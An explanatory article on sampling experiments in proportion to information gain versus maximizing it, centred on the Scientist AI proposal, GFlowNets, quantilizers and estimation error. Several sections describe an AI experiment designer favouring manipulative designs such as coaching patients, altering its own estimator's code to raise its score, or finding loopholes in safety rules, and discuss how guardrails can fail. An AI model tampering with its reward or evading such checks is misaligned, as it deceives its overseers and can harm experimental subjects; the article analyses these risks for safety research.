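# Sampling experiments in proportion to information gain instead of maximizing it

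## Two ways to choose an experiment

Proportional sampling is a way of choosing which scientific experiment to run next. A computer estimates how much each possible experiment would teach, then picks one at random, with an experiment expected to teach twice as much being twice as likely to be picked. The standard method is to run the experiment with the highest estimate.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a prominent plan for safer AI. It proposes an AI system that would help scientists design experiments, sampling them "with probability that increases with the information gain". Sampling in strict proportion to information gain is the simplest rule of that kind. It interests safety researchers because many of them distrust any procedure that maximizes a single score, and random sampling optimizes the score less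 strongly.

Both methods grew out of Bayesian experimental design, which scores experiments before anyone runs them. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* traces the idea to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who in 1956 used information theory to compare experiments whose only purpose is to gain knowledge. In *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) report successes in fields including psychology, physics and neuroscience. They attribute the method's modest uptake largely to the amount of computation it requires.

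### Theories and information gain

A theory here is anything that assigns a probability to each possible result of each possible experiment. It may be a law of physics, a set of values for the unknown numbers in a model, or a map of which genes act on which others. Usually several theories fit the data so far. A Bayesian statistician keeps them all, attaches a probability to each, and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as results come in. A theory becomes more probable when it gave the observed result a higher probability than the other theories did.

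The more evenly probability is spread over the theories, the more uncertain the scientist is. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of each theory's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. Two equally likely theories have an entropy of one bit, the same as a fair coin toss. If one theory has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, the entropy falls to 0.469 bits, and if one theory is certain, it falls to zero.

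*Design Amortization for Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (Kennamer, Walton and Ihler, 2022) gives the example of bacteria that produce a useful chemical. The experimenter chooses the growing conditions and measures the yield to learn how the conditions govern it. The information gained is the entropy before the measurement minus the entropy after it. This difference depends on the yield, so the experimenter can't calculate it in advance and instead averages it over all possible yields, weighting each by its current probability. From here on, unless the text says otherwise, *information gain* means this average, which is the expected reduction, in bits, in uncertainty about which theory is true once the experimenter sees the outcome.

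With x for the experiment, t for a theory and y for an outcome, the formula is

I(x) = Σ p(t) · p(y | t, x) · log₂ [ p(y | t, x) / p(y | x) ],

where the sum runs over every theory and every outcome. Here p(t) is the theory's current probability, p(y | t, x) is the probability that the theory gives to the outcome, and p(y | x) is the average of that probability over all the theories. In words: for each pairing of a theory with an outcome, take the logarithm of how much likelier the outcome is under that theory than it is overall, then average these logarithms, weighting each pairing by its chance of occurring.

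Statisticians call this quantity the mutual information between theory and outcome. It is symmetrical, since learning the outcome reduces uncertainty about the theory by as much, on average, as learning the theory would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. The gain therefore also equals the present uncertainty about the outcome minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the true theory were known. An experiment scores well when its outcome is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict with the right theory. Tossing a coin scores zero because no theory makes the toss easier to predict.

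### Three experiments

Take two theories, each with probability one half, and three experiments that can come out only positive or negative.

| Experiment | Chance of a positive result under theory 1 | Under theory 2 | Information gain (bits) | Maximizer's choice | Proportional sampler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 64% |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.531 | 0% | 34% |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.029 | 0% | 2% |

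Experiment A shows which theory is true, so it removes the whole bit of uncertainty. B comes out positive half the time overall. A positive result raises the probability of theory 1 from 50% to 90%, and a negative result does the same for theory 2. Either way, 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain, so the gain is 0.531 bits. C moves the probabilities only to 60% and 40%, a quarter as far as B does, and yields about an eighteenth as much information.

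These figures depend on what the scientist already believes as well as on the experiments. If she began 90% sure of theory 1, B's expected gain would be only 0.21 bits, and a negative result would make her less certain, taking her back to 50–50. But the gain averaged over possible outcomes is never negative, so it can serve as a weight in a lottery. In a series of experiments, the computer recalculates every gain after each result.

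A *maximizer* is a rule that always picks the experiment with the highest estimated information gain. In the example, it runs A every time. Rainforth and colleagues describe maximizing this quantity as the most common approach and typically the best-performing one. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes maximizing it as the goal of the field.

A *proportional sampler* chooses each experiment with probability equal to its information gain divided by the sum of all the gains. The three gains add up to 1.56 bits, so the probability of choosing A is 1/1.56, or 64%. Weighting each gain by its probability gives an expected gain per experiment of 0.64 × 1 + 0.34 × 0.531 + 0.02 × 0.029 = 0.82 bits. The expected gain is 0.52 bits for a uniform random choice and 1 bit for the maximizer. In this example, the sampler therefore keeps a little over 60% of the maximizer's advantage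 over uniform choice.

The rules differ in *optimization pressure*, the degree to which a selection rule concentrates probability on the highest-scoring options. A uniform choice exerts none and picks A a third of the time. The proportional sampler picks A nearly two-thirds of the time, and the maximizer always picks it. Proportional sampling therefore still favours the top-scoring option, but less strongly than maximizing does.

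### What the score leaves out

No rule yields more expected information from the next experiment than maximizing does. But information gain is calculated only from theories, outcomes and their probabilities, so it doesn't account for whether an experiment injures someone, whether the subjects agreed to take part, or whether the experimenter lied to them. A maximizer would choose a lethal experiment over a harmless one if the lethal one were expected to yield a thousandth of a bit more information.

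Drug discovery has the same difficulty. In *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023) point out that chemists often rank candidate molecules by how strongly they bind to a target protein, because nobody can express the real aim, a medicine that works safely in the human body, as a single number. The strongest binder may also bind to many other proteins and prove toxic. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a starker example, repeated in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), of an AI system that is tasked with making money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

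Omissions of this sort matter more because the missing factors are often related to the score, so the top-scoring experiment can be more dangerous than the others. Suppose one theory predicts that a drug has no effect on blood pressure, and its rival predicts that pressure falls steadily as the dose increases. At a low dose the two predictions are so close that measurement noise makes them hard to tell apart. They differ most at the highest dose on the list, so that dose provides the most information, and a maximizer picks it whether or not the patient would survive. This is an *extreme experiment*, one at the edge of the allowed range. An extreme experiment may be perfectly safe if the range was drawn carefully, but it becomes dangerous when whoever drew the range didn't consider safety.

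A *manipulative experiment* scores well by influencing people, instruments or the estimator instead of by testing a theory. Suppose two theories disagree about whether a therapy relieves pain, and the outcome is measured by patients' own reports. If staff coached the patients on what to report, the answers would be clean and consistent, and an estimator that mistakes consistency for precision would give the design a high score. The true information gain would be zero, because the coached answers would be the same under either theory. A maximizer chooses by the estimated gain, so it could still choose this design. Bengio and Cohen's group warned of a related danger, that an AI designing experiments might try to "tamper with the sources of information gain".

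The same authors connect such failures with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. They say a small ambiguity in an instruction becomes more dangerous as the system searching for ways to satisfy it gains computing power. Similarly, a strong search over millions of experiment designs is more likely to find the coaching study than a weak search over a short list, and a maximizer will then run the study if its estimated gain is the highest.

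Adding the missing factors to the score, or excluding dangerous experiments, helps with harms that someone has thought of and knows how to measure. Sampling in proportion to information gain doesn't require a list of harms, because it lowers the odds of the top-scoring experiment whatever may be wrong with it. But like maximizing, it takes no account of danger, consent or honesty. The most informative experiment has the same chance of being drawn whether it is lethal or excellent, and that chance is still higher than any other experiment's.

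### GFlowNets, quantilizers and Scientist AI

With three experiments, a person can add up the gains and draw one experiment at random in proportion to its gain. Real lists of candidates are too long for that. Jain and colleagues cite an estimate of 10⁶⁰ feasible small molecules. A *GFlowNet* (generative flow network) is a neural network that builds an object step by step, so that each finished object appears with probability proportional to a given reward. Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and colleagues introduced the method in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* for researchers who want many different good candidates, because standard reward-maximizing training tends to settle on one. Yoshua Bengio's *Generative Flow Networks* compares the probability to water that runs from a source through branching channels, with each branch taken in proportion to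 its flow. *Bottom-Up Design of Quantum Optical Experiments Using Discrete Generative Models* (2026) uses a GFlowNet to design laboratory experiments.

A *quantilizer* is Taylor's alternative to the maximizer. It starts from a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each option before scores are considered, and samples from the top fraction q of that distribution, ranked by score. With a uniform base distribution and q at two thirds, a quantilizer would choose experiment A or B with equal probability, for an expected information gain of 0.77 bits. Taylor proved a limit on how much more harm a quantilizer can cause than sampling from the base distribution would. Quantilizing is a standard example of *mild optimization*, which is any method that pursues a high score without maximizing it.

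*Scientist AI*, proposed by Bengio, Cohen and their colleagues in 2025, is an AI that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. In an earlier essay, *AI Scientists*, Bengio compared such a system to a pure physicist "who never does any experiment". The 2025 version adds a GFlowNet that proposes experiments for humans to perform or simulate, and a *guardrail* that separately estimates the probability of harm and rejects the risky ones. The formal safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) covers the component that makes predictions.

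### Pressure and cost

Whether proportional sampling is worth adopting depends on how much optimization pressure remains and what science is lost. Suppose experiment A in the example is the manipulative one, with the same high estimate. The sampler runs it 64% of the time, while the maximizer always runs it. If the estimates don't change, there is an 87% chance that the sampler will run it at least once in two draws.

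How much information is lost by sampling depends on which other experiments are available. With ninety-nine more experiments as weak as C, the maximizer still runs A and learns one bit. The sampler now runs A only 23% of the time and learns 0.31 bits on average, because it is more likely to pick one of the hundred weak experiments than A. If A were manipulative, the added experiments would reduce its chance of being run by the same factor.

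## The experiment generator proposed for Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues describe their experiment generator in a few paragraphs, without equations. They use it to argue that scientific research doesn't need AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. In their view, an AI can calculate probabilities to work out which experiments would be informative, and people can run those experiments.

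### From data to a proposed experiment

The Scientist AI proposal describes research as a cycle in which scientists start with data, form several theories that could explain the data, design experiments to distinguish between those theories, and add the results to the data. Scientist AI would contribute a world model that generates cause-and-effect theories and assigns each a probability. It would also contribute an inference machine that uses those theories to calculate how likely any given answer to a question is, such as whether a drug will lower blood pressure at a certain dose.

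Before any data come in, the world model halves a theory's probability for each extra bit needed to state it, so ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable. Experiments that test only a long theory therefore tend to score low. If a theory has a probability of 1 in 1,024, an experiment that only settles whether it is true has an information gain of about 0.011 bits.

Training the GFlowNet that generates experiments involves scoring many of them, and an exact score requires a sum over every theory and every outcome. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose training a second neural network, the information gain estimator, to approximate the score from a description of the experiment.

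To create each training example for the estimator, Scientist AI first draws a candidate experiment from an exploratory version of the current generator. It then draws a theory relevant to that experiment, choosing more probable theories more often. Finally, it draws a simulated outcome of the experiment, assuming the theory is true. Nobody runs the experiment in a laboratory at this stage.

The estimator's target is the logarithm from the information gain formula, calculated for that one theory and outcome. In experiment B from the earlier table, a positive result has probability 0.9 under theory 1 and 0.5 overall. If the computer draws theory 1 and a positive result, the target is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. If it draws theory 1 and a negative result, the target is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits. Theory 2 gives the same two targets with the results swapped. The target is 0.85 bits nine times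 in ten, so the average is 0.531 bits, which is B's information gain.

No single target equals the gain, so the network has to learn the mean of the targets. Jain and colleagues would train it by penalizing the squared difference between its estimate and the target, because the mean gives the smallest average penalty. They expect one theory and one outcome per experiment to be enough if the network can generalize from similar experiments, so the accuracy of the scores depends on that generalization.

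Bengio and colleagues don't define a "relevant" theory, although the choice affects the score. A theory of ocean currents doesn't help predict the result of a drug trial, so its log ratio would be zero, and drawing many such theories would lower the trial's average. Excluding them avoids this, but the score then measures only the information gained about the remaining theories.

Once trained, the estimator scores each finished design, and the GFlowNet generator learns from that score as its reward, without simulating many theories and outcomes each time. *Bottom-Up Design of Quantum Optical Experiments Using Discrete Generative Models* lists the conditions that suit GFlowNets, including objects built from parts and a reward that is never negative and is easy to define. An experimental protocol has parts, such as the subjects, the dose and the measurement, and true information gain is never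 negative. But true information gain is hard to compute, so the generator needs the estimator.

### The guardrail and the people

Scientist AI itself would serve as the guardrail that checks each proposed experiment. It starts from a safety rule, such as "do not harm the patients", and generates plausible interpretations of it. One interpretation might count a day of severe headaches as harm, while another might count only lasting injury. It then estimates the probability that the experiment violates at least one of these interpretations and rejects the experiment if that probability is above a threshold. Under the proposal, the threshold should be stricter when the estimate is itself uncertain.

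They also say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks. A second copy of the same system would meet that requirement, but it would share the first copy's mistaken beliefs about what is dangerous.

People would run or simulate the experiments that pass. According to the proposal, a narrow system that knows only one field of science would be enough for most research, at least for now.

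### How strongly the generator favours the best experiment

Bengio and colleagues require only that an experiment's probability "increases with the information gain". Strict proportionality meets this condition, but so does almost any rule between choosing uniformly and always choosing the experiment with the largest gain. In the three-experiment example, the proportional sampler picks A 64% of the time. Sampling in proportion to the square root of each gain would lower that share to 53%, and using the tenth power would raise it to 99.8%.

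A GFlowNet samples in proportion to its reward, so the generator samples experiments in proportion to estimated information gain if that gain is the reward. But a developer could use any increasing function of the gain as the reward. According to the proposal, changing a GFlowNet's temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens its probabilities, can also turn it into an approximate optimizer.

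Another phrase suggests maximizing. The proposal calls an experiment informative if it is likely to reduce uncertainty, and adds in brackets "maximize the information gain". This probably means only that the experiment should yield a lot of information, since there would be little reason to sample from a distribution if only the top experiment counted. But a developer who took the phrase literally would build a maximizer.

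The base distribution is also unspecified. If a dosing study has a thousand nearly identical versions, a base that is uniform over individual experiments gives the study a thousand chances of being sampled, while a base that is uniform over kinds of study gives it one.

Bengio and colleagues also don't specify how many experiments the generator should propose or who chooses among them. These choices can matter as much as the formula. In the earlier example with a hundred weak experiments, a single draw picks A 23% of the time. But if a scientist asks for ten independent proposals and runs the one with the highest estimate, she runs A more than 90% of the time, which restores most of the optimization pressure. If she chooses on other grounds, such as safety or cost, she may reduce that pressure instead.

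### The 2023 version

Most of this design comes from a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio. It proposed information gain as the reward for a system that designs experiments, along with an estimator trained on the log ratio. It was also more explicit about proportional sampling. Standard methods for choosing which molecule to test next pick the one that scores highest on an *acquisition function*, which estimates how useful the test would be. Jain and colleagues describe a system, GFlowNet-AL, that samples molecules in proportion to this score instead.

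Jain and colleagues report that GFlowNet-AL did better than various existing methods at designing biological sequences, including peptides that kill microbes, and that its candidates were much more varied. They also describe an earlier test by Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues on a protein involved in heart and respiratory diseases. Simulating how well one molecule binds to the protein takes several minutes, which is too slow for a training reward, so Bengio's team trained a neural network on 300,000 simulated scores and used its predictions as the reward, much as Scientist AI would use its estimator. Their GFlowNet found many more distinct groups of high-scoring molecules than two rival methods did. Jain and colleagues caution that GFlowNets don't always find the highest-scoring candidate, because variety trades off against reward.

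These results show that sampling in proportion to a score can work well on large search spaces. But the researchers were looking for good molecules, so the results don't show how well it works for choosing between theories.

Jain and colleagues also wrote that the decision to run an experiment may depend on its risks and costs as well as on the information it provides, and suggested using information gain per unit of cost as the reward. If experiment B cost a fifth as much as A or C, this reward would raise B's share of the draws from 34% to 72% and lower A's to 27%. The 2025 description of the generator doesn't mention cost.

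Developers could count harm against an experiment's score in the same way, but enough information could then outweigh it. An experiment ten times as harmful as another would score just as well if it were ten times as informative. A guardrail with a fixed threshold would reject an experiment that exceeded it, however informative the experiment was.

The 2023 paper also lets the scientist choose what the information is about. A chemist could ask for information about which molecules bind strongly and have low toxicity, without seeking a complete theory of how they act. Scientist AI's generator would measure information about theories, so it might favour an experiment that explains a mechanism over one that finds a usable drug.

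### The argument for reward matching

Bengio and colleagues give no separate argument that sampling experiments is safer than maximizing. The closest they come is comparing ordinary training methods with a Bayesian approach in their discussion of theories. They say ordinary methods can settle on one of several equally good explanations of the data. If that explanation predicts that an action is safe and an equally good one predicts harm, the system will be overconfident that the action is safe. A Bayesian system keeps both explanations and reports a probability of harm between their two predictions.

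The Scientist AI proposal likens maximizing information gain to reward maximization, and proportional sampling to reward matching. A reward maximizer can converge on any one of several policies that each score better than their neighbours, whereas reward matching aims to find all the ways to get a high reward. Similarly, proportional sampling gives every high-scoring experiment a substantial chance of being chosen.

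Keeping several theories is safer because the system can average their predictions, but this benefit only partly carries over to experiments. A laboratory can't run the average of two experiments. It runs one of them, and if that one is dangerous, the safer designs it didn't run offer no protection.

Another reason for variety, according to Jain and colleagues, is that the score may be an imperfect stand-in for what people want. This is a strong argument in drug discovery, where chemists can test a varied batch of molecules and discard the toxic ones, so a few bad candidates do little damage. But running an experiment can itself cause harm, and a trial that injures its subjects does so before anyone can discard the design. The extent to which sampling reduces the chance of running such a trial depends on the function, the base distribution and the number of draws.

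### Whether the generator has goals

Bengio and colleagues say that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the means to affect the world, and goals. They argue that removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals and very limited means of acting.

The generator fits this description less well than the predictor does. The Scientist AI proposal defines a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. It counts even a classifier as having a preference if its designers artificially give one class twice the weight of another. An experiment generator gives informative experiments more weight than uninformative ones, so by this standard it seems to have at least a weak preference. Its safety therefore depends more on its limited means of acting, and especially on the people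 who decide whether to run the experiments it proposes.

The Scientist AI proposal addresses some of this danger, warning that if people ask the system for plans of action, "sampling high-probability plans might mimic reward maximization". Suppose a scientist asks which steps a research team probably took, given that its trial produced a decisive result. Any step that makes a decisive result more likely also becomes a more probable answer, including coaching the patients. Drawing from the probable answers would then favour many of the plans that a maximizer would choose. The proposal also warns that a goal that is hard to reach within the safety rules may lead the system to loopholes in those rules.

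An experimental protocol is a plan of action, so the warning also applies to the generator. Random sampling doesn't remove the problem if a few manipulative designs have most of the probability.

### Protecting the sources of information

The Scientist AI paper's warning about tampering applies to real-world experiments. As remedies, the paper proposes excluding such tampering from the scope of the experiment and treating the AI's own computations as if they were outside the world where the experiment takes place.

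The second remedy relies on hypothetical questions. Scientist AI can estimate what would happen if its output had no influence on events, for example because someone deleted the output at once. For an experiment, it would estimate what the laboratory would observe if someone ran the protocol in a world without the AI. Suppose a protocol includes a step that alters the estimator's code so that it reports a higher score. The hypothetical world has no estimator to alter, so the step adds nothing to the expected information. The same approach prevents the AI from gaining anything by making self-fulfilling predictions.

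Removing the AI does not address the coaching of patients, because the patients, the staff and the questionnaires all belong to the hypothetical world. The same is true of a miscalibrated instrument or a lie told to a volunteer. The other remedy, excluding hacking from the experiment's scope, could cover these cases, but only if someone has specified what counts as hacking. That would again require a list of harms, which sampling was supposed to avoid.

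The hypothetical world also does not correct a bad estimator. If the network wrongly gives the coaching study a high score, the generator can propose the study without any plan to tamper with anything.

The hypothetical question must also be consistent with what the AI has learned. If the AI considers the imagined world impossible, probabilities in that world are undefined, and any answer would satisfy the training objective. Under the proposal, a second copy of Scientist AI would judge whether revealing the first copy's answer might cause harm. Experiments on AI systems could be an awkward case, because Scientist AI is intended for use in safety research and some of those experiments might involve Scientist AI itself.

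The training method offers some further protection. A conventional reward-maximizing agent can change the world to increase its reward, whereas Scientist AI learns by adjusting its own parameters on a fixed dataset. The generator's reward comes from simulated outcomes, so tampering with a real laboratory wouldn't directly increase it. The reward also covers only one experiment at a time and doesn't include any value from setting up a later one.

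However, the research cycle weakens this separation because the results of proposed experiments become data for the next round. Bengio and colleagues say that feeding Scientist AI's outputs and new observations back into its next query would be a way to turn it into an agent. In the research cycle, people handle the step between rounds. If a laboratory automated that step, the system would look much more like the agent that Bengio and colleagues want to avoid.

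### Work since 2025

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop this kind of AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it began with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero said at its launch that Scientist AI could be used to speed up scientific discovery and to oversee AI agents. A limited search in late 2026 found no published test of the experiment generator.

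LawZero's best-known later result is a mathematical argument, in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that under stated conditions training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The main reason is that training never rewards the predictor for the real-world consequences of its answers, a property the researchers call *consequence invariance*. When the wider system needs to act, for instance by using a tool, separate code that people can audit carries out the action. A guardrail withholds any answer it rates as too risky.

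Bengio summarizes the argument as showing that the predictor can be honest "without itself being an agent that selects outputs to achieve goals". An experiment generator, however, selects its outputs for their score. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio also argues that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so one is unlikely to arise by accident. This argument is harder to apply to a generator, because its developers deliberately favour high-scoring plans.

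An honest predictor would still make the generator safer in one respect. It would supply accurate probabilities for the log ratio, so fewer designs would score well by mistake. But accurate probabilities wouldn't lower the score of a lethal dose that really is the most informative. The predictor could predict that the dose is lethal, and the guardrail would have to use that prediction to reject the experiment.

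## Estimating information gain when the estimate can be wrong

Each experiment in the earlier table has two theories and two outcomes, so its information gain is a sum of four terms. Real problems are rarely so small. In a drug study, for example, a theory may be any combination of rates at which the body absorbs and clears the drug, and an outcome may be a series of blood measurements. The computer then has to estimate the gain from a sample of theories and outcomes, so both the maximizer and the proportional sampler act on an estimate that may be wrong.

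### Two averages, one inside the other

The information gain formula has one average inside another, because p(y | x), the overall probability of the outcome, is an average over the theories. *Nested Monte Carlo* estimates both averages by simulation. In each round, it draws a theory and simulates an outcome from it. It then draws M new theories, computes the probability of that outcome under each one, and uses the average of these probabilities in place of p(y | x). After N rounds, it averages the N log ratios.

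The method is slow because every round needs its own batch. According to Kennamer and colleagues, its error shrinks at best with the cube root of the total number of samples, while the error of an ordinary average shrinks with the square root. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 1,000 times as many samples, compared with 100 times as many for an ordinary average.

The estimates are also too high on average. With a batch of one theory, the estimate for experiment B averages 1.27 bits, although the true gain is 0.531 bits and there is only one bit of uncertainty to remove. With a batch of ten, it averages 0.58 bits. The logarithm causes this bias, because underestimating the outcome's probability raises the log ratio by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

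Variational methods train a neural network to make better use of each sample. In one version, the network learns to guess the theory from the outcome. For each simulated outcome, the method takes the probability that the network gives to the theory that produced it, divides this by the theory's prior probability, and takes the logarithm. The estimate is the average of these logarithms. No network can do better on average than Bayes' rule, so this estimate is a lower bound on the true gain. In experiment B, Bayes' rule gives the favoured theory a probability of 90% after either result. A network that gave it 80% would produce an estimate of 0.48 bits, and an overconfident one that gave it 99% would produce 0.32 bits.

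Another version uses the network to pick the batches for nested Monte Carlo, so that they contain theories that could plausibly have produced the outcome. The estimate is still too high on average, but adding the theory that did produce the outcome to the batch makes it too low. The two estimates therefore bracket the true gain, and a wide gap between them suggests that the estimate is poor.

Earlier variational methods needed a new network for every design. Kennamer and colleagues trained one network that takes the design as an input, so it can score any number of designs. They trained it on the lower bound, which takes little compute, and then used it to calculate more accurate upper and lower bounds. This approach worked well across a broad range of models. The Scientist AI estimator would output the gain directly, without bounds unless its developers added them.

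Researchers can also choose a reward other than information gain because it works better in practice. In *Amortized Active Causal Induction with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Annadani, Tigas and colleagues (2024) trained a system to plan experiments that reveal which genes act on which. A second network reconstructs the map of causes from the data, and the planner's reward is the increase in the number of correct entries. This reward worked better than the log probability that gives a lower bound on information gain. Because the reward requires the true map, the planner trains in a simulator. It outperformed other strategies in simulated tests, but in a real laboratory its choices would depend on how closely the simulator and the second network match real cells.

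### What a sample can't certify

Some outcomes, such as images or measurements of thousands of genes, can carry a lot of information. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no method can certify a large amount of information from a modest sample without assumptions about the distribution. Suppose a method produces a lower bound that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever distribution the samples come from. With N samples, where N is at least 50, there is at least a 96% chance that the bound will be no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so a million samples can certify about 47 bits at most. Certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples.

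The proof resembles the birthday problem. A sample of N values with no repeats may have come from an enormous range of possibilities or from only a few times N² equally likely ones, because repeats would be unlikely in both cases. The sample doesn't distinguish these cases, so the method can't safely report more information than the smaller range could hold. The main term of this limit is 2 ln N, the logarithm of N². *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states a version of the result in terms of sample size, which must grow exponentially with the information to be certified. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in an earlier proof that far smaller samples were enough for accurate neural estimates.

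This limit matters less when an experiment has few possible outcomes, since one with two outcomes can't yield more than one bit. It also matters less when the model supplies a formula for p(y | t, x), because the estimator then doesn't need to work for every possible distribution. It matters most for simulators that produce rich data without giving its probability. With a million samples, a certified estimate would put a 60-bit experiment and a 120-bit experiment at 47 bits or less. If both reached that ceiling, a proportional sampler would choose them with equal probability. McAllester and Stratos propose subtracting one estimated entropy from another instead. The result can be large, but it isn't guaranteed to be a lower or an upper bound.

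### How selection turns random error into bias

Even an estimator that is right on average becomes misleading once a rule selects experiments by their estimates. Suppose 10,000 experiments are each truly worth 1 bit, and the estimation errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. The largest of 10,000 errors is typically about 3.85 standard deviations, so the maximizer picks an experiment with an estimate of about 2.9 bits, even though it is worth only 1 bit.

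The proportional sampler also favours overestimated experiments, but much less strongly. It picks an experiment with estimate s with probability s/Σs, so the average estimate of its pick is

Σs² / Σs = (mean² + variance) / mean = mean + variance / mean.

In this example, the result is 1 + 0.25/1 = 1.25 bits, an overestimate of 0.25 bits. The formula doesn't account for negative estimates, which can't serve as probabilities. About 2% of the estimates here are negative, and setting them to zero only reduces the overestimate to 0.24 bits.

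The maximizer's overestimate also grows with the number of candidates. The experiment it picks has an estimated gain of about 2.3 bits with 100 candidates and 3.4 bits with a million, while the average estimate for the sampler's picks stays at 1.25 bits. Averaging 25 independent estimates for each of the 10,000 experiments reduces the sampler's overestimate to 0.01 bits and the maximizer's to 0.39 bits.

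When many experiments are worthless, random error makes the sampler waste draws on them. Setting negative estimates to zero removes the underestimates that would otherwise cancel the overestimates, so a worthless experiment with the same noise has an average score of 0.2 bits. If 9,000 of the 10,000 experiments were worthless and the other 1,000 were worth 1 bit each, 64% of the sampler's draws would be worthless experiments. The maximizer would almost always pick one of the good ones, but would still overestimate its information gain.

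### Errors that repeat

More computation reduces random error but not *systematic error*, which pushes the estimate for a given experiment the same way every time. Suppose the 10,000 experiments are again worth 1 bit each and the estimates have no noise, but a fault adds 2 bits to the estimates for 100 of them. The maximizer always picks one of those 100. The sampler picks one 2.9% of the time, compared with 1% for a uniform choice. If the fault affected half the list, the sampler would pick an overestimated experiment 75% of the time. Sampling limits the effect of a rare fault, but it doesn't correct the estimates and gives little protection against a common one.

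A trained neural estimator can turn random errors into systematic ones. Chance in the training data may cause it to score some type of experiment too high, and it will then repeat that error for similar designs. Errors in the prior probabilities of the theories also matter. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* notes that the ranking of experiments is sensitive to the prior, and that estimating from a sample has an effect similar to changing the prior. It proposes lowering the score to allow for other priors close to the chosen one.

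The most serious systematic errors come from a *misspecified* model, one that doesn't include the process that produces the data. *DiffBED* (Saravanan, Knowles and colleagues, 2026) shows why maximizing the estimated gain tends to select experiments with these errors. It writes the estimated gain as the true gain plus two error terms. One measures how far the model understates the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the true theory were known. The other measures how far the model overstates the present uncertainty about the outcome, and it usually does little to offset the first.

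For example, suppose a model wrongly gives experiment C the probabilities of experiment B. Its predicted chance of a positive result is 90% under theory 1 and 10% under theory 2, when the real chances are 60% and 40%. The predicted overall chance, 50%, is still correct. But the predicted uncertainty about the result once the true theory is known is 0.469 bits instead of 0.971, so the estimated gain is 0.531 bits when the true gain is 0.029. A search for experiments with high estimated gain will tend to find such overconfident predictions.

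### Experiments chosen with the wrong model

Saravanan and colleagues tested this on the standard problem of choosing where to place a sensor to find hidden signal sources. They made the model accurate inside eight circles and wrong elsewhere. The maximizer often put the sensor outside the circles, and it located the sources less accurately than choosing randomly among realistic positions. Taking the highest-scoring of 1,000 realistic candidates also gave worse results than taking the highest-scoring of five. The researchers attribute this partly to the larger pool containing more unusual positions, and partly to the winner's curse, in which picking the highest score tends to pick an overestimate.

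In another test, a simulated eyewitness saw four images at a time and ranked the two that looked most like a suspect. The maximizer produced meaningless pixel noise that had high estimated gains, and 50 rounds revealed almost nothing about the face. DiffBED instead samples from realistic images, giving more weight to those with higher estimated gain, and it recovered the face much better. DiffBED also restricts the search to realistic images, so the improvement may not come from sampling alone. In a similar test with ratings of shoes, always choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 real images did slightly better than DiffBED.

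Much simpler models can fail in the same way. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) simulated 1,000 experiments of 100 measurements each. The true relationship was a quadratic curve, and the model fitted to the data was a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic. With the quadratic and the cubic, which can represent the true curve, maximizing information gain reduced prediction error faster than random sampling did. With the straight line, it led to worse predictions than random sampling, and the gap was larger when the line was a poorer fit.

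The best places to measure a straight line are the two ends of the range, because small errors there tilt the line least. The failure occurs because measurements at the ends can't reveal a bend in the middle. For data that follow y = x², the line through the two ends has six times the mean squared error of the best straight line. In this kind of model, the choice of measurements doesn't depend on earlier results, so the computer keeps measuring at the ends whatever it observes.

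A proportional sampler would do much better here. Let u run from −1 at one end of the range to 1 at the other, and let v be the average of u² over the measurements so far. After many measurements, the gain from another measurement at u is roughly proportional to 1 + u²/v. The maximizer measures at the ends, where the gain is largest. With a uniform base distribution, the proportional sampler settles at v = 1/√5. It then measures near the ends about 3.2 times as often as near the middle, and its line has about 15% more squared error than the best line. This calculation covers only one kind of modelling error, and Sloman and colleagues didn't test proportional sampling.

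A simulated study of how people choose between gambles gave similar results. The computer could offer 200 gambles and assumed that people follow expected utility theory, in which they weigh each outcome by its probability. When the simulated people instead followed prospect theory, which describes real choices better, maximizing information gain again led to worse predictions than random sampling. Assuming more noise in the data reduced the problem, and in the straight-line study, a tenfold increase in the assumed noise removed it. But the computer then learns less from each result.

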